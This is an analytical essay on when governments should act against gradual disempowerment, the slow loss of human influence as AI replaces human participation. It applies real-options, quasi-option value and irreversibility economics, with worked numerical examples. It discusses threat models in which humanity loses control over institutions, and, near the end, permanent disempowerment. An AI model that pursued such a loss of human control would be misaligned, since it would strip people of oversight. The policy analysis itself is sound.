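# Waiting for Evidence or Acting Early on Structural AI Risk: Option Value Under Uncertainty

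## The choice between acting now and waiting for clearer signs

Structural AI risk is harm that comes from how artificial intelligence (AI) changes institutions, incentives and power, rather than from a single accident or misuse. One such risk is gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. This loss has no single moment of failure, so a government that fears it must decide for itself when to respond. It can adopt a costly policy now, on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence, by which time the policy may no longer work.

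For choices like this, economists use real-options analysis to value the ability to postpone a commitment, and sequential decision analysis to find the best first step given the steps that can follow. The central quantity is the option value of waiting, which is the expected gain from being able to decide later with better information instead of committing now.

### Gradual disempowerment as a hypothesis

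In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the question of why large institutions serve people. They argue that this is partly because people deliberately control institutions by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because institutions have needed people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and beliefs and customs need people to carry them on. An institution that depends on people has a reason to keep them fed, educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders want.

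AI weakens that dependence because it can substitute for human work and judgement. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. People steer production through their spending, which their wages pay for. If AI does most of the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Output could still grow fast, and people might even become richer while directing a shrinking share of economic activity, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

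For the state, the argument rests on a comparison with rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or similar revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less need to listen to them. A government that drew its revenue from AI profits would be in a similar position, and if it also automated its police and offices, it would no longer employ the soldiers or clerks who might refuse an order. In culture, the harm an idea can do has so far been limited, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to vanish with them. That limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems produce and pass on among themselves.

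States regulate markets and voters discipline states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels can carry influence in the wrong direction. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying and publicity, which win them rules and public attitudes that bring more automation and more profit. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a state makes up for lost wages by redistributing income from AI, it eases an economic problem but creates a political one, because citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. Competition also pushes firms and governments to reduce human control, because those that keep people in charge when doing so is less efficient lose ground to those that don't.

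All of this is an argument about mechanisms, supported by history and analogy. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, and an oil state is an imperfect stand-in for an automated one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the danger and none that checks it. He argues that political mobilisation, or people's resentment at being pushed, could make the path branch or reverse. This objection is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They reply that economic power can sway public opinion and that automated surveillance can weaken protest. The two sides disagree about how strong the resistance would be, and argument alone does not settle that.

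The disagreement matters for timing because a society that waits keeps its ability to correct course if resistance grows as losses mount, but loses some of that ability if the losses weaken resistance. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, takes the more pessimistic view. It argues that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge culture, so they may never experience cultural drift as a loss. A government therefore has good reason to treat gradual disempowerment as a hypothesis that evidence can make more or less probable, and to ask what would be lost by responding if the hypothesis were false.

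### Three interventions and what they cost

An intervention here means a costly policy meant to stop or slow the loss of influence. The most direct is a law that limits delegation by reserving certain decisions, such as refusing a disability claim, for a human official who has examined the case. Such a law would require more staff and time. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that an automated system helped the US Department of Veterans Affairs cut its average processing time for a claim from 141 days to 81, and a strict review rule would put some of that gain at risk. The faster processing has critics too, and the department reported 94% accuracy per issue but only 83% per claim. The number of claims also limits how much such a rule could cover. The agency that runs Medicare receives 4 to 5 million claims a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators,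 or 8,000 to 10,000 claims per investigator per day. No legislature could require a person to read them all, so the law would have to pick out the decisions that matter most.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the sale of tokens, which are the small units of text that language models read and write and that providers bill for. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect ten cents on each dollar's worth of tokens. The tax would apply only to final consumption and exempt sales between businesses, so as to discourage investment less. They leave open for research how much of the surcharge companies would pass on to customers and how much useful activity it would deter, and they concede that it might slow innovation. But they are firm that governments should pass such a tax before those governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens.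 Kulveit and colleagues also list taxes on AI revenue among the possible remedies, but a state that lives on such taxes begins to resemble the rentier state they fear. The revenue therefore helps only if citizens keep some control over how the state spends it.

The third policy is meant to spread control of the systems without the security risks of publishing the models. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt proposes legally requiring AI developers to give outside firms deep access to their models, so that those firms can adapt the models to the interests of different users. Some of the security risks would plausibly remain, since each additional firm with deep access is another place a model can leak from, and developers would have to build and guard the interfaces.

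Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value people forgo under a limit, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of when to make such rules is older than AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what people now call the dilemma of control. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* reprints his short version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

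*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. Knowledge comes late because the effects of a technology depend on how people build it into products, jobs and habits. Meanwhile, control weakens because those people acquire an interest in keeping the technology. The article checks the dilemma against several decades of experience and finds it real but far from absolute. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and were able to clean them up afterwards because the pollutants were measurable and the means of control were familiar. In civil aviation, little was known about rare failures, but the risk came from standardised equipment run by competent organisations, and engineers could build in several layers of safety.

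Gradual disempowerment has neither advantage. Its causes lie in how people and institutions respond to AI, which the article counts among the hardest kinds of risk to manage. The article also names AI as a technology too diffuse and loosely defined for well-targeted rules. The approach that succeeded with cars, letting the harm grow and catching up later, works only if the damaged system can tolerate the delay without collapsing or changing irreversibly. That was mostly a reasonable assumption for air quality, but whether it holds for human influence over institutions is the central point in dispute.

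Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge, who did not conclude that control is hopeless, advised societies to keep their options open, avoid relying on any one technology and prefer decisions they can correct when they turn out badly.

### Two opposite meanings of waiting

Advice to keep options open does not specify which step to postpone. If a minister postpones the rule on human review, agencies go on automating. Postponing automation until more is known in effect already imposes a rule, and the public goes without faster decisions in the meantime. Either choice can be described as waiting for evidence, but neither leaves things unchanged.

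Each minister can also claim the option value. The first can argue that holding back a review requirement preserves the freedom to write a better law later, since the requirement would create an office, a budget and a group of people who will defend both, and a badly drafted law can outlive its reasons. The second can reply that holding back adoption preserves the freedom to automate later, since an agency that automates lets its experienced caseworkers go, rebuilds its procedures around the software and stops training successors. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, gives a hint of how this can happen, reporting a US Department of Agriculture official's view that the department can no longer sustain human review of AI. The stated reason is staff cuts, with no suggestion that AI displaced the reviewers, but the department would still have to hire people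 before it could comply with a later review rule.

Option value can be used in the same way to argue for acting early or for waiting, so by itself it supports neither. Other things being equal, it favours postponing whichever step is harder to undo. A step counts as irreversible here if nobody can undo it later, or if undoing it would be hard enough to change the decision, and this varies from case to case. A legislature can write an expiry date into a rule. Agencies also abandon AI tools. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that roughly 9% of the uses listed in the US government's 2025 inventory had already ended. However, dropping a pilot project is much easier than rebuilding a profession. From here on, "waiting" means postponing the intervention while AI adoption continues, unless otherwise stated.

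### Beliefs, evidence and expected cost

A government that waits in this sense hopes to learn whether the drift is harmful. It starts with a prior probability, the chance it gives to that hypothesis before the next evidence comes in, and updates it when the evidence arrives. The size of the update depends on how likely the sign is if the drift is harmful, compared with how likely it is if the drift is harmless. A sign that is twice as likely in the harmful case doubles the odds of harm, so odds of one to four (a probability of 20%) become two to four (about 33%). A sign that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change the odds, however striking it looks.

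Figures on AI adoption are close to uninformative. The US government's inventory listed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives the earlier counts as 2,133 for 2024 and roughly 700 in the 2023 list. Part of the latest rise comes from changes in reporting, which is how NASA's spokeswoman explained the agency's jump from 18 uses to 425. Use among small firms has risen too, though less steeply. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) summarises a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's own business programme, in which the share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in August 2026. These are not typical firms, and only 15% of them had fully built AI into their core operations.

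None of these numbers measures disempowerment. In an inventory, a tool that tidies prose and a tool that decides claims each count as one use, and adoption would rise quickly whether people were keeping their influence or losing it. The effects on work are also small so far. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese account of a survey of about 6,000 firms in four countries, says that 69% of firms use AI and more than 90% reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. The adoption figures do establish that a good deal changes during a year's wait. Whether a slow loss of influence would produce a clearer sign is a separate problem.

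Deciding whether to act requires weighing both the probability of a loss and its size. The expected cost of a course of action is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 has an expected cost of 5. If the government had to intervene now or never, it would compare the certain cost of the policy with the expected cost of never intervening, which is the probability of harmful drift times the loss it would cause. Assuming the policy works, the government should intervene whenever the second amount is larger, so a large enough loss can justify action even when its probability is fairly low.

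In most real choices, the government can act now, never act, or wait and intervene only if signs of harm appear. Acting now can be better than never acting and still be worse than waiting. The gain from waiting comes from the cases where the drift turns out to be harmless and the government never pays for the policy. Part of that gain, which economists call quasi-option value, exists only because information will arrive before the next decision. The whole gain must be weighed against the cases where the drift is harmful and the government intervenes late, at a higher cost, or not at all.

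## How the value of waiting is calculated

A two-period model is enough to quantify this choice. In the first period, the government either adopts the intervention or waits. If it waits, it can decide again in the second period, using whatever it has learned.

### A running example

The numbers here are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose the drift is harmful with probability p = 0.2. If it is harmful and nobody corrects it, society loses D = 100. The intervention costs K = 12 and prevents the whole loss. Acting now costs 12 for certain, while never acting costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 in expectation. If a government had to choose between acting now and never acting, it should act now, because that lowers the expected cost by 8.

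Suppose instead that the government can wait without loss until the second period, when it will know whether the drift is harmful. There is a one in five chance that it is harmful and the government pays 12; otherwise the government pays nothing. Waiting costs 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 in expectation, which is 9.6 less than acting now. The government should therefore wait, even though the probability and the loss are the same as before, when acting looked right.

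All of that 9.6 comes from information. A government that waited and learned nothing would still have to choose in the second period between paying 12 and expecting to lose 20, and it would pay the 12. Delay alone therefore saves nothing, so the quasi-option value is the full difference, 12 − 2.4 = 9.6.

### The general cost of waiting

Waiting is rarely so favourable, and three more quantities describe what can go wrong. The detection probability s is the chance, if the drift is harmful, that a clear sign appears during the wait. The lock-in probability q is the chance, if the drift is harmful, that intervention stops being possible during the wait. The cost multiplier m is the cost of intervening after the wait divided by the cost of intervening now. The expected cost of waiting is then:

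p[s(qD + (1 − q)mK) + (1 − s)D]

If the drift is harmful and a sign appears, the government is too late with probability q and loses D; otherwise it intervenes at the later cost, mK. If the drift is harmful but no sign appears, the government does nothing and loses D. The formula multiplies the expected loss by p because a government that waits loses nothing when the drift is harmless. If a sign is certain to appear (s = 1), there is no lock-in (q = 0) and the cost does not rise (m = 1), the formula reduces to pK, which is the 2.4 of the simple case.

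The formula assumes that there are no false alarms, so a sign never appears when the drift is harmless. It also assumes that a late intervention, if still possible, works as well as an early one, and that no harm builds up during the wait. These assumptions make waiting look better than it is. The formula also leaves out discounting, the usual practice of counting a future cost as smaller than the same cost today. This omission makes waiting look slightly worse than it is.

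The last assumption is that the government does nothing if it sees no sign. This is sensible only when signs are reliable enough for their absence to be reassuring. If s is 0.5, a period without a sign lowers the probability of harm from 20% to about 11%. The expected loss is then about 11, less than the loss of 12 from intervening, so the government should do nothing. If s is 0.4, the probability falls only to about 13%, and the government should intervene even without a sign. With q = 0 and m = 1, this is the case whenever s is below about 0.45. The formula then overstates the expected loss from waiting, because it assumes the government does nothing when a sensible government would intervene.

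### Irreversible development

Economists first worked out this reasoning for land, in two independent 1974 articles on projects that do irreversible damage. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible project too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the damaging activity somewhat.

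Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument in a simple form. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. If the planner develops it now, later news is worthless, because there is nothing left to decide. If the planner preserves it, the value of having done so depends on whether news arrives. Let X be the future benefit of preserving the land and Y the future benefit of developing it. Without news, the planner has to pick whichever use has the higher average. With news, the planner can pick the better use in each case as it turns out. The gain from the news is

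E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y]),

where E means the expected value. This gain is the quasi-option value, and it can't be negative, because a planner who receives news can always ignore it. In the running example the quantities are costs, so the government looks for the smaller number instead of the larger one, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a wild relative of corn that grows in a mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce a perennial corn if the land stays wild. With partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and that of preserving it at $0.763 billion. A planner who looked only at these averages would develop the land if development paid even slightly more than preservation in the present. Once the planner allows for what research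 might discover, development has to pay at least $328 million more in the present, even though preservation has only a 25% chance of bringing any future benefit.

These results make irreversible projects harder to justify but don't rule them out. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare quasi-option value to a tax on development that corrects a planner who ignores future information. Development can still be worthwhile after the tax. They wrote the paper partly to answer the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had argued that quasi-option value might be negative. In their view, he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative when the benefits of development are large enough.

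Some evidence suggests that people reason this way without the algebra. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports an experiment that found strong support for the prediction that people who expect more information before their next choice take a less irreversible position today. Estimates from real policies are scarcer. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. If the same is true of AI, a better estimate of D could be more useful than a more refined theory of waiting.

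### Why a positive quasi-option value does not settle the choice

Quasi-option value measures what news is worth to a government that has already decided not to act now. It doesn't show whether that decision was right. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, therefore compared it with the value of information in the whole decision, where the government is free to choose the best first step both with and without news. He proved that the two values are different and that quasi-option value, in the version that Fisher and Hanemann give, is always at least as large as the value of information in the whole decision.

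The running example shows how far apart they can be. The table still assumes that detection is certain and that there is no lock-in, and varies only the cost of intervening later. Acting now costs 12 in every row.

| Cost of intervening later | Cost of waiting without news | Cost of waiting with news | Quasi-option value | Value of information in the whole decision | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
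| 12 | 12 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 | Wait |
| 18 | 18 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 8.4 | Wait |
| 72 | 20 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 0 | Act now |

When the later cost rises from 12 to 18, waiting becomes less attractive, but the quasi-option value rises because it compares an informed wait with an uninformed one, and the uninformed wait has become much worse. The value of information in the whole decision falls because it compares the informed wait with the government's best choice without news, which is to act now at a cost of 12. In the last row, the government should act now, and the news is worth nothing because the decision is already made, but the quasi-option value is still 5.6.

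These results come from an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann found that some of them need to be modified when a planner can choose any level of development between none and all. This matters for AI policy because a legislature can restrict some uses and leave others alone.

### Investment timing and a dispute over two option values

A separate line of work began with companies' investment decisions. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel asked when a firm should invest in an irreversible project whose value and cost keep changing unpredictably. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this approach in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). These models don't require a date on which the uncertainty is resolved. The firm invests only once the project's value exceeds its cost by a sufficient margin, because investing gives up the chance to wait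 for more information.

Dixit and Pindyck define option value as how much more an investment opportunity is worth to a firm that can invest now or later than to one that must invest now or never. Their simplest example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year on the price will be either $100 or $300 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, even though the firm gives up this year's sale. The option value is therefore about $173.

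For the same factory, the quasi-option value is about $227, which is what the news is worth to a firm that waits. A firm that put off building for a year but learned nothing would expect to gain about $545, or about $227 less than a firm that waited and learned the news. The quasi-option value is about $55 higher than the Dixit-Pindyck value, which also subtracts what the firm loses through the delay itself.

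This difference caused a long argument. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, claimed that the two values were formally equivalent, which would have allowed environmental economists to borrow freely from the theory of financial options. He reasoned that the option to postpone a decision and the information learned in the meantime are each valuable only because of the other. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, replied that the proof was flawed. They divided the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is the gain or loss from delay when nobody learns anything. In the factory example, the pure postponement value is the loss of $55.

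Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) responded to an earlier version of that reply in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* They found that both sides had left out a case. The two values can be equal if a decision-maker who expected no new information would also have waited, as Fisher seems to have assumed. They differ if that decision-maker would have acted immediately, unless delay itself costs nothing. The first row of the table shows this exception, where an uninformed government pays 12 whether it acts now or later, and both option values are 9.6. In the second row, delay costs an uninformed government 6, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 14.4 − 6 = 8.4.

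A later paper, *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), goes further by recommending that applied work drop quasi-option value. It identifies the Dixit-Pindyck value with a standard quantity in finance, which is how much more an option is worth than it would yield if the holder used it immediately. Quasi-option value corresponds to a much more unusual contract. It also requires a fixed date for the later decision, but many environmental choices have no such date, and neither does the choice of when to regulate AI. The paper also makes a practical objection, which the table supports, that quasi-option value by itself is a poor guide in exactly the cases where the decision is difficult.

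The same paper's claim that Hanemann was wrong about the bound is less convincing, because it treats the value of information as identical to the Dixit-Pindyck value. The two differ for projects that would lose money if started today but make money if started next year, even if nobody learned anything in between. The Dixit-Pindyck value includes that improvement. In Hanemann's framework, an uninformed planner can also start next year, so the improvement isn't a gain from information and the bound holds.

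*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) describes a use for both measures. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value is the simpler signal to postpone, but quasi-option value shows how much of the gain from waiting comes from learning. To decide using quasi-option value, a government must add it to what Traeger calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later even if it learns nothing. It should act now only if the net benefit of acting now, compared with never acting, exceeds that sum. In the first row of the table, the net benefit is 20 − 12 = 8. The simple option value is also 8, since a government that learns nothing can still pay 12 later to avoid an expected loss of 20. Adding the quasi-option value of 9.6 gives 17.6, which is more than 8, so the government should wait.

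The easiest method for a government is to work out the full cost of waiting and compare it with the cost of acting now. An official who then adds quasi-option value as a further point in favour of waiting counts the same information twice. Fisher and Hanemann made a similar point in 1985, when they agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it.

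### The case for a "regulatory real option"

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies this theory to AI bills. It starts from the pacing problem, the observation that technology develops faster than law. Rinehart takes the widening gap as a reason to hold back, rather than to hurry as people usually do. He argues that a government that changes its rules for every innovation is likely to get some of those rules wrong, and that waiting shows where the problems are.

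Rinehart borrows the concept of a real option from finance. A firm with a real option has the right to invest but no obligation to do so, so it can invest now or defer the decision. Rinehart argues that regulators are in the same position, since they can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more. He concludes that the value of a new regulation includes both its immediate net benefits and the value of preserving future flexibility.

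The argument for waiting depends on existing law protecting people in the meantime. Rinehart points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI, along with consumer protection law, product recalls and many court cases. He accepts that keeping regulators' options open creates uncertainty for companies, which is why they often want clear rules. But he thinks rushed and poorly designed state laws could leave everyone worse off. He answers the objection that the risks are too great to wait by saying that the existing tools are robust and that speculative risks are a matter for the federal government. He adds that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks.

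Rinehart is right to reject the now-or-never test. Under that test, the government in the running example would spend 12 when it could wait at an expected cost of 2.4. He is also right that people tend to overlook the law that already applies. But his argument requires an early law to be hard to undo, which is true of only some laws, and he doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

### Whether the option to regulate survives the wait

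The weakest premise is that a legislature that waits will still be able to act later. A share option is a contract that fixes the price and the last date for using it, and a court will enforce it. A legislature has no such guarantee. Its formal power to pass a law may last indefinitely, but it also needs enough votes, officials who can carry the law out, and companies that cannot block or evade it. If any of these weakens during the wait, the law becomes more expensive or impossible. Rinehart's argument in effect assumes that neither will happen, which sets q at zero and m at one.

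This is a reasonable approximation for many of the harms that AI bills address. If a lender's software discriminates against applicants, they can sue under existing law, and a few more years of AI adoption won't take away the court's power to hear the case. Regulators can also sometimes catch up after a long delay, as they did with car pollution. Rinehart was writing about AI bills in general and did not discuss gradual disempowerment, so it would be unfair to treat his essay as an answer to that problem.

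But the premise assumes that much of what people fear about gradual disempowerment won't happen. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the political effects of automation, the process that regulation is meant to stop also makes the option to regulate less valuable. The existing tools on Rinehart's list would not help much either, since most of them require someone to have broken a rule or sold a defective product. A company that lawfully replaces its staff with AI or an agency that lawfully automates its decisions has done neither.

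His remark about detection has a similar problem. Suppose detection is perfect and the cost of intervening doesn't rise, but there is a 60% chance that a harmful drift makes intervention impossible during the wait. Waiting then costs 0.2 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 12), or about 13, more than the 12 it costs to act now. The government would detect any harmful drift, but more often than not it would be too late to intervene. Nobody has measured q for AI, and 60% may be far too high. But the case for waiting depends on q, and its value can't be derived from finance theory.

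## Two kinds of irreversibility that pull in opposite directions

The lock-in probability q describes damage that nobody can undo, but a policy can also be hard to undo. If a government sets up a review office, trains its staff and makes companies rebuild their software, most of the money spent is gone even if the drift later proves harmless. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) showed that these two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects on timing.

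Pindyck's argument concerns pollution policy. A power station can't recover the money it spends on a scrubber to clean its exhaust, so a policy that leads it to install one has a sunk cost. The standard cost-benefit test compares adopting the policy now with never adopting it. This ignores the chance to learn first that the scrubber is unnecessary, so the test approves some policies too early. But pollution in a lake or the atmosphere can last for decades, and a policy that prevents it brings what Pindyck calls a sunk benefit. The test also ignores the value of securing that benefit before it is too late, so it rejects some policies that are worth adopting now. Either error can be the larger one, depending on the numbers in a given case.

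### Pindyck's two-period example

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers a single pollutant. An industry emits 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does $20 of damage every year it remains in the environment, and 2% of the accumulated stock disappears annually. A policy that permanently ends the emissions would cost $2 billion, none of it recoverable. At an interest rate of 4%, the damage it prevents has a present value of $2.5 billion, so the policy passes the standard test by $0.5 billion.

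The government can also wait ten years, after which it will know whether a ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Both are equally likely. It would then adopt the policy only if the damage is $30, since the policy is worth its cost only above $16. The table shows what the government gains and loses by waiting, in billions of today's dollars, and how the result changes if the pollutant disappears at only 1% a year.

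| Effect of waiting ten years | 2% of the stock disappears each year | 1% of the stock disappears each year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving on the policy | 1.330 | 1.330 |
| Damage from ten more years of emissions | −0.824 | −0.989 |
| Damage from later emissions if the government never adopts the policy | −0.419 | −0.503 |
| Net gain from waiting | 0.087 | −0.162 |

The saving is less than $2 billion because the government has an even chance of still paying for the policy ten years later. With the faster decay, waiting is better by $87 million, even though the policy passed the standard test. With the slower decay, each ton does damage for longer, so the government should act now. The policy and the information are the same in both columns.

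Pindyck then makes the future more uncertain without changing the average, by supposing that a ton will do either no damage or $40 of damage a year. The gain from waiting rises to $506 million, even though the worse outcome is now more damaging. With the slower decay, the gain is still $341 million. If the damage turns out to be high, the government adopts the policy whether it waited or not. Greater uncertainty mainly changes the case where there is no damage, in which a government that acted early has spent $2 billion to prevent nothing. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", because only the consequences of the good outcome affect the value of waiting.

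### Break-even points in the running example

In the running example, the sunk cost is the 12 that the government pays for the intervention. Suppose that detection is certain and the cost doesn't rise. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.2 × (100q + 12(1 − q)), which equals 12 when q is about 55%, so acting now is better only if q is higher. Even with a 50% chance that a harmful drift would become impossible to correct, waiting would cost 11.2 and would still be slightly better. The threshold for acting now is this high because there is an 80% chance that the intervention would be wasted.

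The tolerance falls if the government can get some of its money back. Pindyck considers a government that repeals its policy if it learns that the damage is low. If repeal recovers 90% of the cost, acting now is worth $98 million more than waiting. Acting now becomes the better choice only when the recoverable share reaches about 75%. Below 62.5%, the option to repeal is worthless because renewed emissions would do more damage than the refund is worth.

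That lower limit doesn't apply to the running example, where a drift that proves harmless does no damage at all and any refund is worth having. If the government can recover half the cost, acting now costs 12 − 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, and the break-even value of q falls to 27%. If f is the share of the cost that the government can recover, the general formula is:

break-even q = (1 − f) × [(1 − p) / p] × [K / (D − K)]

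The break-even point therefore falls in direct proportion to the recoverable share. The calculation assumes that a government will still find out whether the drift was harmful after it intervenes, which may not be true if the intervention removes what the government needed to observe.

Something like the good news principle holds here too. If the loss were ten times as large and one tenth as likely, the expected loss would still be 20, but the break-even value of q would rise from 55% to about 60%, because the government would need the policy even less often. Calling a possible loss catastrophic therefore doesn't strengthen the case for acting early if its probability is reduced to match. A loss of 200 at the original probability does strengthen the case, lowering the break-even value to about 26%. These results assume a government that cares only about expected cost. One that is especially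 averse to very large losses would act sooner.

### Which force is stronger

Most of the economic literature has found that the sunk cost of policy matters more. Pindyck's 2001 paper also has a version in which the government can act at any time and the estimate of damage keeps changing. With his main set of numbers, the government should adopt the policy only when the expected benefits are more than twice the cost, even though the pollution in this version never disappears.

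Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, argue that this result is partly built into the models. In Pindyck's version, emissions continue at a fixed rate until the policy stops them. Nobody can choose to pollute less in the meantime as a precaution, so the permanence of the damage creates no option value to weigh against that of delaying the policy.

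In Pommeret and Prieur's own model, a planner makes both choices. Emissions are useful for production but add to a stock of pollution whose harmfulness changes unpredictably. The planner can stop emitting but can't remove past emissions at will, which is a reason to emit less. The planner can also pay once for a clean-up that reduces the stock to the desired level, and this option makes it safer to pollute in the meantime. Pommeret and Prieur compare the resulting pollution with the level a planner would choose if they ignored both kinds of irreversibility.

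A planner who accounts for irreversibility pollutes more than one who ignores it if the clean-up is cheap, and less if it is expensive. The two effects cancel out at about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. Pommeret and Prieur take their main estimate of $27.28 from a widely used climate-economy model, so the permanence of pollution has the larger effect in their calibration. In their closing section they attribute the result to the irreversibility of policy, but their numerical results show the opposite. They expect the result to be weaker if the planner could pay for a clean-up more than once.

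In the same model, greater uncertainty makes the planner pollute less but also postpone the clean-up, so whether the planner is cautious depends on which decision one looks at. Sims finds a similar ambiguity in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, which models Asian carp invading Lake Michigan. Lasting damage begins at a tipping point that the government can still avoid. The lake may cross it when damage reaches a critical level or because of a random event, and the government chooses both when to act and how strictly. Sims accepts that economic irreversibility is often stronger, and uses the lake to explain why arguments about policy persist. People disagree about how irreversible the damage is, and they also mean different things by precaution, since both an early but mild policy and a late but strict one can be called careful.

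The usual finding does not carry over to AI unchanged. In most of these models, ten years of delay adds ten years of pollution, but the policy still works as well as it would have earlier. Lock-in is a more severe form of irreversibility because delay can eliminate the remedy. Pommeret and Prieur's result is more useful here. If a society could later rebuild lost human influence with modest resources, it could reasonably delegate more to AI now, but if rebuilding would take far more, the same uncertainty is a reason to delegate less from the start.

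### When irreversible damage does not favour caution

Expecting better information often favours avoiding irreversible damage in the meantime, such as the loss of wild land, but this irreversibility effect has exceptions. Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a general test. Expecting to learn more favours a larger first step only if a slightly larger step is worth more, on average, to someone who will be well informed later than to someone who won't be. In many problems it is worth less, or the answer depends on the kind of information. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2007) later re-examined which conditions are necessary for the effect and which are sufficient.

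Climate change turned out to be one of the difficult cases. Alistair and David Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even a simple model of it need not show the effect. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but society can make up for emitting too much today by emitting less later. The irreversibility matters only if society learns something so bad that it would want to emit less than nothing. If that never happens, the prospect of learning can be a reason to do less now. Pommeret and Prieur report that in simulations by the economist Charles Kolstad, society never wanted to emit less than nothing, and learning led to weaker controls and higher emissions.

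According to Pindyck's summary, Kolstad also found that faster learning lowers today's emissions if the policy has no sunk cost, but can raise or lower them if part of the cost is sunk. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996), Kolstad reached the same general result with a two-period model, in which the outcome depends on how fast the pollution decays and how fast pollution-control equipment wears out.

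In the running example, the prospect of information can make a government less cautious even though the possible damage is permanent. Let q be 30%, so that there is a substantial chance of irreversible harm. A government that expects to learn nothing should act now and pay 12, since waiting would only add the risk of being too late. A government that expects certain detection should wait, at a cost of 0.2 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 12), or about 7.7. If half the cost of the policy is recoverable, however, acting now costs 7.2, so even the government that expects certain detection should act now.

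The same reasoning applies to a single agency that has automated too many of its decisions. If even the worst evidence would only lead it to stop automating new ones, it can do that later, so it doesn't matter much that the earlier steps are permanent. Their permanence matters if the evidence would make the agency want its former caseworkers back and it could no longer get them.

### What would make disempowerment irreversible

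People can lose influence and later regain it, as they have after many dictatorships. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it.

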